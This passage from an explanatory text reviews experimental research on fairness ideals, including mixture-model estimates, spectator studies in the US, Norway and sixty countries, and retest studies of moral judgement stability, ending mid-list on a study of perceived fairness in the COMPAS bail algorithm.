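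Individual proposals are better evidence, although they mix two things. A student in person 1's position who asks for 800 may think that 800 is fair, or may think that 500 is fair and be greedy. Cappelen and colleagues represent the conflict with a utility function:

$$V_i(y) = \gamma y - \beta_i\,\frac{(y - m)^2}{2X}$$

Here $y$ is the amount that student $i$ proposes to keep, and $m$ is what the student's ideal says is fair. The number $\gamma$ measures how much people value money, and $\beta_i$ measures how much this student minds departing from the ideal. The penalty grows with the square of the departure, so taking a little too much costs hardly anything and taking far too much costs a lot. The best proposal for the student is

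$$y^* = m + \frac{\gamma}{\beta_i}\,X$$

unless that exceeds the whole amount, in which case the student takes everything.

An example with three invented students, Ingrid, Jonas and Kari, shows how a second game helps. In the first game, all three are in person 1's position and ask for 800. In the second, each invests 100 and their opponent invests 200, both at the fourfold rate, which makes a total of 1,200.

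| Student and ideal | $\gamma/\beta_i$ | Fair income, first game | Asks for | Fair income, second game | Asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid, strict egalitarian | 0.30 | 500 | 800 | 600 | 960 |
| Jonas, liberal egalitarian | 0.13 | 667 | 800 | 400 | 560 |
| Kari, libertarian | close to 0 | 800 | 800 | 400 | 400 |

Kari and Ingrid look identical after one game. Kari's restraint in the second shows that she made her first demand on principle, whereas Ingrid's 960 is more than any of the three ideals can justify.

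### Estimating shares without sorting people

Unlike the choices of Ingrid, Jonas and Kari, real students' choices also have a random part. Cappelen and colleagues model this with a random utility model, in which the probability of proposing $y$ is $e^{V(y)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{V(s)}$ over every amount $s$ the student could have proposed. With only two options, this would be the Bradley–Terry formula.

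They then fit a mixture model. Let $\lambda_{SE}$, $\lambda_{LE}$ and $\lambda_L$ be the shares of the population that hold each ideal. The probability of everything student $i$ did is

$$L_i = \lambda_{SE}L_{i,SE} + \lambda_{LE}L_{i,LE} + \lambda_{L}L_{i,L}$$

where $L_{i,SE}$ is the probability that a strict egalitarian would have made student $i$'s proposals, and likewise for the others. Nobody knows how much student $i$ cares about fairness, so each of these probabilities is an average over the possible values of $\beta_i$. The researchers assume that the logarithm of $\beta_i$ follows a bell curve, and estimate the curve's centre and width together with the shares. Their final estimates are the ones that make all the students' proposals, taken together, as probable as possible.

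| Ideal | Estimated share | Approximate 95% range, from the standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 43.5% | 26–61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 38.1% | 21–55% |
| Libertarian | 18.4% | 5–31% |

The ranges are wide, so the study doesn't show whether strict or liberal egalitarians were more common. It gives better evidence that the students did not all share one ideal, because leaving any of the three ideals out of the model made it fit the proposals much worse.

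The shares also depend on which ideals the model includes, because it has to count people whose real ideal is missing under one of the ideals that remain. When Cappelen and colleagues removed the liberal egalitarian ideal, the estimated share of strict egalitarians rose to 67.4%. When they removed the libertarian ideal instead, it was 51.3%.

Fewer students split the money equally than the model classifies as strict egalitarians, mostly because those who believed in equal shares still kept something extra. The students varied widely in how much they cared about fairness. About 35% cared so little that their most likely choice was to offer nothing, another 35% acted mostly in line with their ideal, and the rest compromised between their ideal and their own gain.

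Cappelen and colleagues did not classify individual students by ideal. Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the three ideals would require, and someone who keeps everything in both games could hold any of them. Even when a student's proposals favour one ideal, they rarely rule out the others. Suppose Ingrid's two proposals would have a probability of 10% if she were a strict egalitarian, 8% if she were a liberal egalitarian and 5% if she were a libertarian. Combined with the estimated share of students holding each ideal, these figures give a 52% probability that she is a strict egalitarian, 37% that she is a liberal egalitarian and 11% that she is a libertarian. If 100 students had made the same proposals, labelling each with the most probable ideal would count all 100 as strict egalitarians, when the best estimate is 52.

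All of this assumes that people bring a fixed ideal to the game. They might instead pick whichever ideal favours them, which the paper calls "moral wriggling". Where the ideals disagree, a student who did this every time could justify keeping 59.3% on average instead of 50%. Students kept 73% in those cases and 71% in the cases where every ideal recommends an equal split. This small difference could easily be chance, but only 44 proposals came from the equal-split cases, so the test could have missed a moderate amount of wriggling.

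### Judging how other people share

Researchers can keep self-interest out of fairness judgements by asking people about someone else's money. Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2020), in *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated*, showed 313 participants a fictional player who had $10 and chose how much to give another player. Participants rated each gift on a scale from bad to good. They then learned how much the recipient had given to somebody else in an earlier round, and rated the same gift again. They did this 121 times, once for each combination of current and earlier gifts in whole dollars from $0 to $10.

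Each participant's ratings form a curve that runs from the smallest gift to the largest. Andrejević and colleagues used functional principal component analysis to find the main ways these curves differ between people. Before participants knew anything about the recipient, they differed in how much they admired gifts of more than half, how harshly they judged small gifts, and how much they favoured an even split. The researchers interpret these as differences in the importance of norms of generosity, selfishness and equality. Together, these three differences account for about 94% of the variation between the curves.

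Most participants changed their standard when they learned what the recipient had done. Someone who had approved of generosity in general might now ask whether the giver was more generous than the recipient had been. A substantial minority had held back from condemning small gifts until they knew the context, and a different minority was lenient throughout. A mild rating of a $2 gift could therefore come from someone who tolerates selfishness or from someone who first wants to know whether the recipient deserved more.

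This analysis gives each person a score on every norm, so a person can care about several of them, whereas Cappelen and colleagues' model gives each person exactly one ideal. Psychologists have made a similar change to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a widely used survey of moral concerns. Its later version replaces a single fairness scale with separate scales for equality and proportionality, and a respondent can score high on both. Tom, who would give Ana £55, is easier to understand on this view, because he may care about both equality and proportionality.

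Neither kind of study can show whether people fall into types, because the mixture model assumes types and the component analysis assumes continuous differences. To compare the two, researchers would have to fit both to the same answers, preferably many from each person.

Personality might explain some of the differences. In *How Do Basic Personality Traits Map Onto Moral Judgments of Fairness-Related Actions?*, Andrejević, Smillie and colleagues (2021) used data from the same 313 people, psychology undergraduates at an Australian university who had also filled in a personality questionnaire. Agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and extraversion were related to how people judged generosity and selfishness. The links seemed to come from these broad traits rather than narrower ones such as compassion or assertiveness. Because the researchers calculated many correlations without firm predictions,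 they gave weight only to traits that correlated above 0.10 with several norms. A correlation of 0.10 is still weak, accounting for only 1% of the variation between people.

People can also agree in their judgements and then act differently. In *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025), a player could take a bonus that reduced another player's earnings. On average, 75 participants rated giving up the bonus 0.82 for social appropriateness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and taking it 0.26. When 70 other participants faced the choice themselves, they gave up the bonus only 33% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from never to always.

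Lugrin and colleagues modelled these judgements and choices and identified four types of people. One type was always selfish, and another was selfish when helping cost a lot. A third chose whatever made the total largest, and a fourth tried above all not to harm the other player. These types describe people's motives, so two people of different types might still agree about what is fair.

Participants' ratings may have agreed partly because of how the researchers asked for them. The researchers wanted to measure the group's norm, so they paid participants for guessing what most others in the session would say. Participants with unusual views therefore had a reason not to report them. Andrejević and colleagues asked people for their own judgements and found much more disagreement.

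### Impartial spectators

An *impartial spectator* divides money between other people and has no stake in the result. Cappelen and colleagues thought small changes of wording might sway people who give up nothing, because they don't have to show that they would act on the ideal they endorse. Spectator experiments reduce this problem by making the decision real, since the workers whose money is being divided receive whatever the spectator decides.

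*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reviews this research. In one study, 15-year-olds in Norway decided as spectators whether to equalise the earnings of two people, one of whom had earned a third as much as the other. Teenagers from families with little income and education chose equality more often than the rest. The same teenagers also divided 100 kroner between themselves and a partner, after each had earned 50. All three ideals recommend an equal split there, so giving the partner less shows selfishness, and the two groups did not differ on this measure. The poorer teenagers were more likely to hold an egalitarian ideal, but they cared about fairness as much as the others. Using both tasks let the researchers separate ideals from selfishness without a complicated model.

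Views of fairness also seem to vary with age. In another of the Norwegian studies, most fifth graders were egalitarians, while from seventh grade onwards most children accepted inequality that came from what people had done but not from luck. The review calls this view *meritocratic* and equates it with liberal egalitarianism.

In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) recruited about 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway to study whole populations. They also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paired them. One worker in each pair initially got $6 and the other nothing, and a spectator could then redistribute the money. The researchers randomly gave each spectator one of three versions of this choice.

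- In the luck version, a lottery had decided who got the $6.
- In the merit version, the more productive worker had got it.
- In the efficiency version, a lottery had decided again, but redistribution was wasteful. For every $2 taken from one worker, the other received only $1.

Each spectator made only one decision, so no one fully revealed their idea of fairness. A spectator who left $6 with the more productive worker could be a meritocrat or a libertarian. But the researchers assigned spectators to versions at random, so the groups should contain roughly the same mix of people and can be compared.

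Suppose 30% of the luck group leave the lottery winner with more, and 75% of the merit group leave the more productive worker with more. The 25% who equalise earnings even in the merit version are egalitarians. The 30% who accept inequality from a lottery are libertarians. The remaining 45% are meritocrats, who would accept inequality due to merit but not luck.

This works only if nobody accepts inequality from luck but rejects it from merit. Someone might do so because they think a lottery gives everyone a fair chance, but that it is wrong to pay a slower worker nothing for finishing the same job. Let $R$ be the share of people who think this way. They would count as libertarians in the luck group and as egalitarians in the merit group, so the estimated shares of libertarians and egalitarians would each be too high by $R$, and the share of meritocrats would be too low by $R$. If $R$ were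 5% in the example, the true shares would be 20% egalitarians, 25% libertarians and 50% meritocrats. With one decision per person, the researchers can't check how common this combination of views is, though it sounds unusual.

Almås and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure the inequality that remained after the spectators' decisions. For two people, this is the difference between their incomes divided by the total, so it is 1 if one worker has everything and 0 if both have the same. Across the three versions, Americans left an average Gini of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24.

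The countries differed mainly because the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians. A stronger American belief in rewarding merit doesn't seem to explain the difference, since meritocrats made up an estimated 37.5% of the Americans and 42.5% of the Norwegians. In both countries, the cost of redistribution had little effect on what spectators did.

People also disagreed widely within each country. In both, conservatives accepted more inequality than other people, although this political gap was smaller than the gap between the countries. Education had no consistent effect. In *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, a comment on the study, Barr and Miller (2019) point out that highly educated Americans accepted significantly more inequality than less educated ones, while in Norway the less educated accepted slightly more.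 A study of only one of these countries could therefore have led to a general conclusion about education that is wrong for the other.

### Sixty countries

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. The polling company Gallup surveyed representative samples in 2018. The workers again came from an online marketplace. Spectators could leave the $6 where it was, change the division to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. In the efficiency version, the last two options became $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each. The researchers adjusted the amounts to each country's prices.

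Across the whole sample, the source of inequality mattered far more to people than the cost of reducing it. In a draft also called *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) reported that changing the source from luck to merit raised the average Gini by 0.26. Adding a cost to redistribution raised it by only 0.05, even though equalising pay then destroyed a third of the money.

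Countries disagreed most about luck. In the draft's rankings, spectators in Norway left the least inequality after a lottery, followed by those in Canada and the Netherlands, while spectators in China, Vietnam and India left the most. When the inequality came from merit, spectators in Bangladesh, Tanzania and Malawi left the least, and those in Vietnam, Estonia, China and the United States left the most. A country can therefore tolerate one kind of inequality and not another. According to the 2022 review, people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted less inequality from luck than people elsewhere, and more from merit.

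Among the 60 countries, the United States ranked 28th for the inequality that spectators left after a lottery, close to the middle. It had seemed unusually libertarian next to Norway, which was the more unusual of the two. Even in the merit version, Norwegians left the ninth-lowest level of inequality. But changing the source of inequality from luck to merit had its fourth-largest effect in Norway. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, described Norway as meritocratic rather than egalitarian. The libertarian view was most common in China and India.

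The press release for the published version, AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, associates the meritocratic view with countries that are richer, more equal, more democratic and more individualistic, but the pattern has many exceptions. The 2022 review gives a correlation of 0.62 between a country's share of meritocrats and the logarithm of its income per person, so income accounts for a little under 40% of the variation between countries. In the draft, changing the source from luck to merit had a bigger effect in Egypt and Jordan than in the United States. So it seems too simple to call meritocracy a Western idea, as Tungodden does, even if it is most common in the West.

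The worldwide share of people who hold each view is less clear. *A global geography of justice*, a column in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, puts meritocrats at about half of the participants, egalitarians at around 30% and libertarians at just under 20%. It also gives an average Gini of 0.366 for inequality due to luck, which is inconsistent with those shares. Meritocrats and egalitarians both equalise earnings that come from a lottery, so if they made up 80% of participants, the average Gini in the luck version could be at most 0.20.

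If the averages are correct, they limit what the shares can be. The three options have Ginis of 1, 0.5 and 0, so to reach an average of 0.366, at least 36.6% of spectators must have let a lottery winner keep a larger share. The column's average for merit is 0.678, so at most 32.2% can have divided the money equally in that version, as egalitarians would. These averages imply a merit effect of 0.31, somewhat larger than in the draft.

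Figures for single countries are less certain. Most countries had about 1,000 spectators, or about 330 per version if they were split equally among the versions. The share of meritocrats is a difference between two such groups, so chance could move it by up to about 8 percentage points in either direction. The figures are precise enough to distinguish Norway from China, but not to rank similar countries.

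A country's average Gini can also hide a large division within its population, since Almås and colleagues report substantial support for the libertarian and egalitarian views in many countries. Ordinary background characteristics are weak predictors of which side a person is on. In the draft, women left a Gini only 0.013 lower than men did, and the differences by income and education were even smaller.

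### What the short list leaves out

In the US–Norway study, 87% of spectators fitted one of the three views. That share is high for such a short list, but some of these spectators may not hold the view they fitted.

Libertarians are the hardest to identify. A spectator who leaves a lottery winner with $6 counts as one, but may just have been reluctant to interfere with strangers' pay. In most countries reluctance can't be the main explanation, because people interfered readily in the luck version and much less in the merit version. In India and China, where the source of the inequality made the least difference, reluctance would look much the same as a belief that luck is fair. Researchers could separate the two by starting some pairs at $3 each and asking spectators whether the lottery winner should get more. A libertarian might then move money to the winner, while a reluctant spectator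 would leave the split as it was.

A follow-up study suggests that the difference between China and Norway is deep. Tungodden told Science Norway that adults in the two countries also decided whether to even out rewards between children. Adults in China accepted almost as much inequality due to luck between five-year-olds as between adults, while adults in Norway accepted almost none between the children. The original result is therefore less likely to come from a special attitude to paid work, but reluctance to interfere could still explain it.

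Meritocrats are a mixed group too. Liberal egalitarians in Cappelen and colleagues' study reward people for what they chose to invest, whereas meritocrats in the spectator studies reward productivity, which depends on talent as well as effort. Someone who thinks that Ana should earn more for trying harder, but not for having quick hands, would count as a liberal egalitarian in Cappelen and colleagues' study but might divide the money equally in the spectator studies. The 38.1% of liberal egalitarians among the business students and the 42.5% of meritocrats in the Norwegian public are therefore not directly comparable.

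The 60-country study also gave spectators only three options, so it may overstate how many people reject rewards for merit. If one worker did 60% of the work, as Ana did, payment in proportion to output would be $3.60 and $2.40. The closest option was $3 each, so a spectator who believed in exact proportionality might have chosen it and been counted as an egalitarian. This would be more likely if spectators assumed that the two workers had performed about equally well.

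The list omits other standards of fairness. Under Rawls's draft principles, the strength of a claim can depend on need, but the spectators did not know whether either worker was poor. Unlike people who divide a family's income or a team's bonus, they also did not know the workers personally or have to live with the result.

The sums were also small, but the choices seem to reflect views that extend beyond the $6 at stake. In the draft, people who left less inequality in the experiment were also more likely to want their government to reduce the gap between rich and poor, and spectators in countries with more unequal incomes tended to accept more inequality. People's beliefs about why some are rich and others poor were also related to their policy views, but not to their choices as spectators.

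The business students each made two decisions and the spectators in the 60 countries each made one, so neither study can show whether a person would decide the same way a month later.

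## How much disagreement is stable difference, and how much is noise?

People who share a norm will still sometimes disagree, because everyone makes mistakes. Before researchers treat disagreement as a sign of different standards, they need to estimate how much disagreement mistakes alone would produce.

Suppose Rosa and Samir hold the same norm and choose between two options in each of many cases. Each of them slips, giving the wrong answer by that norm, in 10% of cases, and their slips are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them slips. Rosa slips alone in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases and Samir in another 9%, so they disagree in 18% of cases. Only disagreement beyond 18% would be evidence that they hold different norms.

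Researchers don't know the error rate in advance, but a retest gives them the baseline directly. If Rosa answers every case twice, with independent slips, her own two answers also differ in 18% of cases. Let $p_R$ and $p_S$ be the probabilities that Rosa and Samir choose option A in a particular case. Then

$$D_{\text{between}} = p_R(1-p_S) + p_S(1-p_R)$$

$$D_{\text{within}} = p_R(1-p_R) + p_S(1-p_S)$$

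$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = (p_R - p_S)^2$$

Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often the two people disagree with each other, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often, on average, each disagrees with their own earlier answer. The difference between these rates is zero if both people have the same probability of choosing A. If Rosa chooses A 90% of the time and Samir 10%, they disagree with each other 82% of the time, and each disagrees with their own earlier answer 18% of the time.

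For a large group, with both rates averaged over everyone, the stable share of the variation in answers to a case is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{within}}}{D_{\text{between}}}$$

In the four-part sum, this share covers both the rater's general leaning and the particular response to the case.

Slips are not always independent. If a confusing sentence misleads Rosa and Samir in the same cases, their disagreement could fall from 18% to zero. Other influences could make them slip in different cases, but that would raise their disagreement to 20% at most, their combined rate of slips. A retest can mislead when someone remembers a careless first answer and repeats it. The slip is then mistaken for a stable view, so the baseline comes out too low and the stable share too high.

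Error rates also vary from case to case. Suppose people make mistakes 40% of the time in the hardest quarter of cases and never in the rest. The average is still 10%, but in the hard cases two people with the same norm disagree 48% of the time. A researcher who applied the 18% baseline to those cases would infer a moral divide that does not exist. Researchers therefore have to estimate the baseline from the same cases in which they measure disagreement.

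### Kidney choices over ten sessions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected data that allow this comparison. They asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. After exclusions, the first study had 19 people and the second had 52. In the second, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, their weight and the hours they could work after the transplant.

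The same six comparisons appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers intended three to be easy and three to be contested. They switched the patients' positions and reordered the features to make the repeats hard to recognise. For each comparison, they measured how often each participant gave their own more common answer. In the second study, this figure averaged at least 99% for the easy comparisons and 86% to 88% for the contested ones. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six.

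Boerstler and colleagues do not calculate a stable share for these comparisons, but the averages and spreads they report are enough for a rough estimate.

| Comparison in the second study | How the choices split | Two people disagree | One person's two answers differ | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy comparisons | At least 99 to 1 | About 1% | About 1% | Close to zero |
| First contested comparison | 63 to 37 | 47% | 21% | 54% |
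| Second contested comparison | 53 to 47 | 50% | 20% | 59% |
| Third contested comparison | 72 to 28 | 40% | 18% | 56% |

In the easy comparisons, the little disagreement there was looks like noise. In the contested ones, people disagreed with each other more than twice as often as with themselves, and a little over half of the variation was stable. With only 52 people, each of these shares could be off by about ten percentage points either way. In the most contested comparison in the first study, about two-thirds of the variation was stable, but that estimate comes from 19 people.

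Misclicks probably explain little of the wavering. The same people were almost perfectly consistent in the easy comparisons, and when a window asked them to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. They don't seem to have rushed, either. In one contested comparison, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for answers that matched it.

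People wavered most when their other choices implied that they scored the two patients similarly. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, since a near-tie gives each patient close to a 50% chance of being chosen. Someone whose weights never change will therefore sometimes choose one patient and sometimes the other, perhaps because they don't mind which patient gets the kidney or because they feel torn.

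Boerstler and colleagues also made a broader comparison by fitting a statistical model to each person's answers from each session and using it to predict every possible choice between two patients. The predictions matched about 80% of the time when the two models came from different sessions of the same person, and about 74% of the time when they came from different people. On these figures, people agree with themselves only slightly more than with other people, which at first seems to contradict the table.

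However, the comparison is uneven because each single-session model was fitted to about 60 answers, while the models that represented different people were fitted to all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers. Models fitted to less data contain more error, which lowers the figure for agreement within a person. To measure this error, the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule and fitted models to them. The single-session models agreed on only 88% to 89% of predictions, even though the same rule had produced all the answers.

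The researchers take the remaining gap, from 88% down to 80%, as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But someone with fixed weights and some noise in their answers would also fall short of 88%, because noisy answers produce less accurate models. A simulated person who makes errors at a realistic rate would have been a better baseline than one who never makes them. The repeated comparisons are better evidence of how consistent people are, because they don't depend on a fitted model.

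### Changing answers and changing models

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the study. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five. The sessions were about two days apart, and each had 60 comparisons between kidney patients who could differ on eight features, such as child dependants, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

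Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so each person saw each one six to ten times. Two of the six had few trade-offs, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. Another two had two features favouring each patient and the rest equal, and the last two had four features favouring each patient.

The *response stability* of participant $i$ on comparison $S$ is

$$RS(S;i) = \frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ chose the dominant response for } S}{\text{number of times } i \text{ saw } S}$$

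where the dominant response is the patient whom that person chose at least half the time. Someone who chose the same patient in eight out of ten presentations has a response stability of 0.8 and an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six comparisons, and was lowest for the two with few trade-offs.

These percentages understate how changeable people are. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers in about 32% of pairs of responses to the same comparison. Instability also cannot exceed 50%, because the more common answer always makes up at least half of the total. A person who tossed a coin every time would have an average instability of only 34% to 38%, depending on how many times they saw the comparison, so an instability of 20% is more than half of what coin-tossing would produce.

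*Model stability* measures whether a person's way of deciding stays the same from session to session. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session's 60 answers and used the models from two sessions to predict answers to the same 10,000 random comparisons. They corrected the rate of agreement for chance, so that 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Model stability was slightly lower for sessions further apart, with a correlation of −0.12.

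The two measures can diverge. Someone who finds the repeated comparisons nearly tied may keep changing their answers even though their weights hardly change. Someone else may answer all six consistently while changing weights that matter only in other comparisons. The researchers split participants into four groups at the median of each measure.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models across sessions | Participants | How they decided over time |
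|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with relatively few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed them in a similar way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with large shifts in their weights |

A median split labels about half of the participants unstable however steady they are, so the group sizes do not show how common instability is. The correlation between instability in people's answers and instability in their models is more informative. It was 0.65, meaning that people with unstable answers usually had unstable models too.

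The method may produce part of this link. Noisy answers lead to noisy estimates of a person's weights, so someone with fixed standards who answers carelessly could end up in the last group. Members of that group did answer faster than people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable.

Keswani and colleagues also report that the weights in the last group shifted more and more over the sessions. Their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only increase with time, and errors in estimating the weights add to it. The increase is therefore weak evidence that these people adopted new standards. The researchers mention participants answering more randomly as a possible explanation.

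### What instability costs a predictive model

Instability makes people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everybody's answers pooled. Its gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group, so the smaller gap doesn't show that pooling solves the problem.

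Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicted the usual answer would be wrong 20% of the time. A high error rate therefore doesn't mean a model has misjudged someone's values.

If people's standards and level of noise stay the same, a model should be about as accurate a week later as the next day, but its errors should increase if their standards drift. In the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training when the model learned from the first, third or fourth session. For the second session, the trend just missed statistical significance.

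Something about these participants probably changed over time, then, but perhaps not their standards. Errors would increase in the same way if participants tired of the study and answered less carefully in later sessions.

The groups with stable answers pose a similar problem. Suppose a participant, Nadia, starts by weighing up dependants, waiting time and years of life gained. By the final session, she picks whoever would gain the most years. She may have thought about hundreds of cases and realised that years of life matter most to her. Or she may be tired and using a rule that lets her finish sooner. Her choices would be the same either way, so a researcher who has only the choices can't tell which explanation is right.

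Stable answers are therefore not proof of conviction, since a shortcut is easier to apply consistently than a careful weighing of eight features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers should also collect people's reasons. Reasons have their own problems, however. In their study, the people with the most stable answers relied on few features but rated more of them as important. A complementary test would be to repeat the comparisons after a long rest, because effects of fatigue should fade and a considered change of mind should last. (Which of Nadia's views an AI system should follow is a further question.)

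### Do changed judgements last?

The study of moral dilemmas mentioned earlier, which renamed its characters between sessions, included a test of this kind. In each of six dilemmas, somebody could cause one death to prevent five. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of the 288 people in the analysis moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas.

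Of these people, 241 also gave usable answers in a third session about a week later. The odds of a reversal between the second and third sessions were about five times as high for someone who had already reversed between the first and second. If most of the earlier reversals had come from reflection, the new judgements should have lasted. In addition, 16% of participants said that they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, but they accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. Self-reports aren't conclusive, because people don't always know why their judgements change, but both results suggest that most of the reversals were noise.

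The average correlation between a dilemma's ratings in the first and second sessions was 0.66. If noise is independent across sessions and equally large in both, the expected correlation is

$$r = \frac{\text{variance of stable differences}}{\text{variance of stable differences} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

On that assumption, about two-thirds of the variation between people was stable, ranging from 55% to 74% across the dilemmas. The stable part includes any habit of using high or low numbers. The other third includes changes of mind as well as noise, though the third session suggests there were few such changes.

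Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgements about dilemmas where killing one person saves five were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires about moral views in general, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire. This was true on all three measures of stability he used.

### Differences that last for months

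A week or two is a short time over which to test whether a moral standard is stable. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) tested university students in Zurich twice, three months apart. In each session, the students faced the same 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person. In 78 of these, the other person had first acted kindly or unkindly towards them.

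The researchers fitted a mixture model. Cappelen and colleagues had specified their fairness ideals in advance, but this model estimated what the types were like as well as how common they were. Three types emerged:

- Strong altruists made up roughly 40% of the students. They would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when they were ahead, and 19 cents when they were behind.
- Moderate altruists made up roughly 50%. They would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind.
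- Behindness-averse students made up roughly 10%. When they were behind, they would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from the other person.

Bruhin and colleagues found similar types in both sessions. They also report that the assignment of individuals to types was stable over time, which the first result alone would not show, since the same types could persist while people switched between them.

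Two of the researchers' decisions somewhat weaken this evidence for stability. They excluded 14 of the 174 students who attended both sessions for making very inconsistent choices, and those students' answers would contain the most noise. Putting them back hardly changed the description of the three types. The researchers also chose the number of types partly by whether the types stayed the same between sessions. When the model had two or four types, they did not, so the stability of the three types is partly a result of how the researchers chose the model.

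Knowing a student's type also helped to predict whether the student would repay trust or reward and punish players in other games, almost as well as separate estimates for each student did. This suggests that broad types capture most of what is persistent and predictable about these students' choices. However, the model wrongly implied that behindness-averse students would never repay trust. They did so when the cost was moderate.

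These choices also involved the students' own money. A student can be reliably generous without having a settled view about how two other people should share a bonus, so the study is better evidence of stable generosity than of stable fairness ideals.

### How large is the stable part?

The kidney comparisons and the moral dilemmas give similar estimates, although they use different measures. When people disagree about a contested case, between half and three-quarters of the variation between them seems to last for a week or two. Easy cases show hardly any stable difference between people.

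The estimate could be too high, because some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, and because people who return for several sessions may answer more carefully than those who drop out. It could be too low, because it treats changes of mind as noise. Keswani and colleagues had many more participants than the earlier kidney studies, so their data could provide a more precise figure, but their analysis does not combine disagreement between people and within people into one estimate.

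The estimate applies to a single answer. If 56% of the variation in single answers is stable, as in one of the contested kidney comparisons, averaging four answers per person to the same comparison would raise the stable share to about 84%, provided the noise is independent each time. A person's first answer can therefore be a poor guide to their stable view even when most of a group's disagreement is stable.

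None of these studies directly measures how much of the disagreement over the fairness ideals in the economic experiments is stable. Kidney choices concern fair division, but a kidney can't be shared, so they don't show whether someone favours equal shares or shares in proportion to effort. Two retests of the fairness scale in the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire gave correlations of 0.68 and 0.46, but that scale does not separate equality from proportionality, so Rosa and Samir could both score high on it every time.

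The missing figure affects the estimates from the spectator experiments. Suppose everybody is a meritocrat, but 10% of decisions are mistakes. In the luck version, 10% of spectators would let a lottery winner keep more, and would be counted as libertarians. In the merit version, 10% would equalise earnings, and would be counted as egalitarians. The study would then report 80% meritocrats, 10% libertarians and 10% egalitarians, even though everybody is a meritocrat.

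More generally, if spectators slip at a rate $e$ in both versions, the estimated share of meritocrats is the true share multiplied by $1 - 2e$. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden estimated that 42.5% of Norwegians were meritocrats. With a slip rate of 10%, the true figure would be about 53%. A population of only meritocrats would produce the 42.5% estimate if the slip rate were about 29%, which is well above the average instability in any of the repeated kidney comparisons. Noise is therefore unlikely to have produced all of the egalitarians and libertarians, but it may have produced some of them. The slip rate is unknown because the spectators never judged the same division twice.

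## Do people who disagree hold different standards, or see the case differently?

Two raters can hold the same standards and still consistently disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben used different packing machines, and nobody has measured how much the machines affect output. Rosa and Samir both believe that effort should earn more and luck should not. Rosa assumes that Ana's 20 extra boxes came from a faster machine, so she proposes £50 for Ana. Samir assumes that the machines are equally fast and proposes £60. Rosa and Samir will probably repeat their answers if asked again next month, because neither has learned anything new about the machines.

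Rater $i$'s judgement of case $j$ can be written, leaving out noise, as

$$y_{ij} = f_i(b_{ij})$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the rater's reading of the case, meaning what the rater believes about the facts, and $f_i$ is the rule that turns a reading into a judgement. Rosa and Samir have the same $f$ and different $b$. In the four-part sum, both kinds of difference can end up in the particular response, so a retest can't separate them. Researchers have to ask people how they read the case, or tell everyone the facts.

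### One rule, many readings

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked people for both their readings and their verdicts. They told American respondents that judges in Broward County, Florida, use a computer program to help decide which defendants can go free on bail before trial. The program, COMPAS, predicts crime from a long questionnaire. Respondents considered ten kinds of information that it uses, such as school grades or friends' arrests, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that using each was fair. They also rated eight properties of each kind of information:

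- whether it is reliable, relevant to the decision, and private (three properties)
- whether a person can change the thing it describes by choice
- whether that thing can cause someone to breach bail
- whether using the information can cause a vicious cycle, or harm groups that the law protects (two properties)
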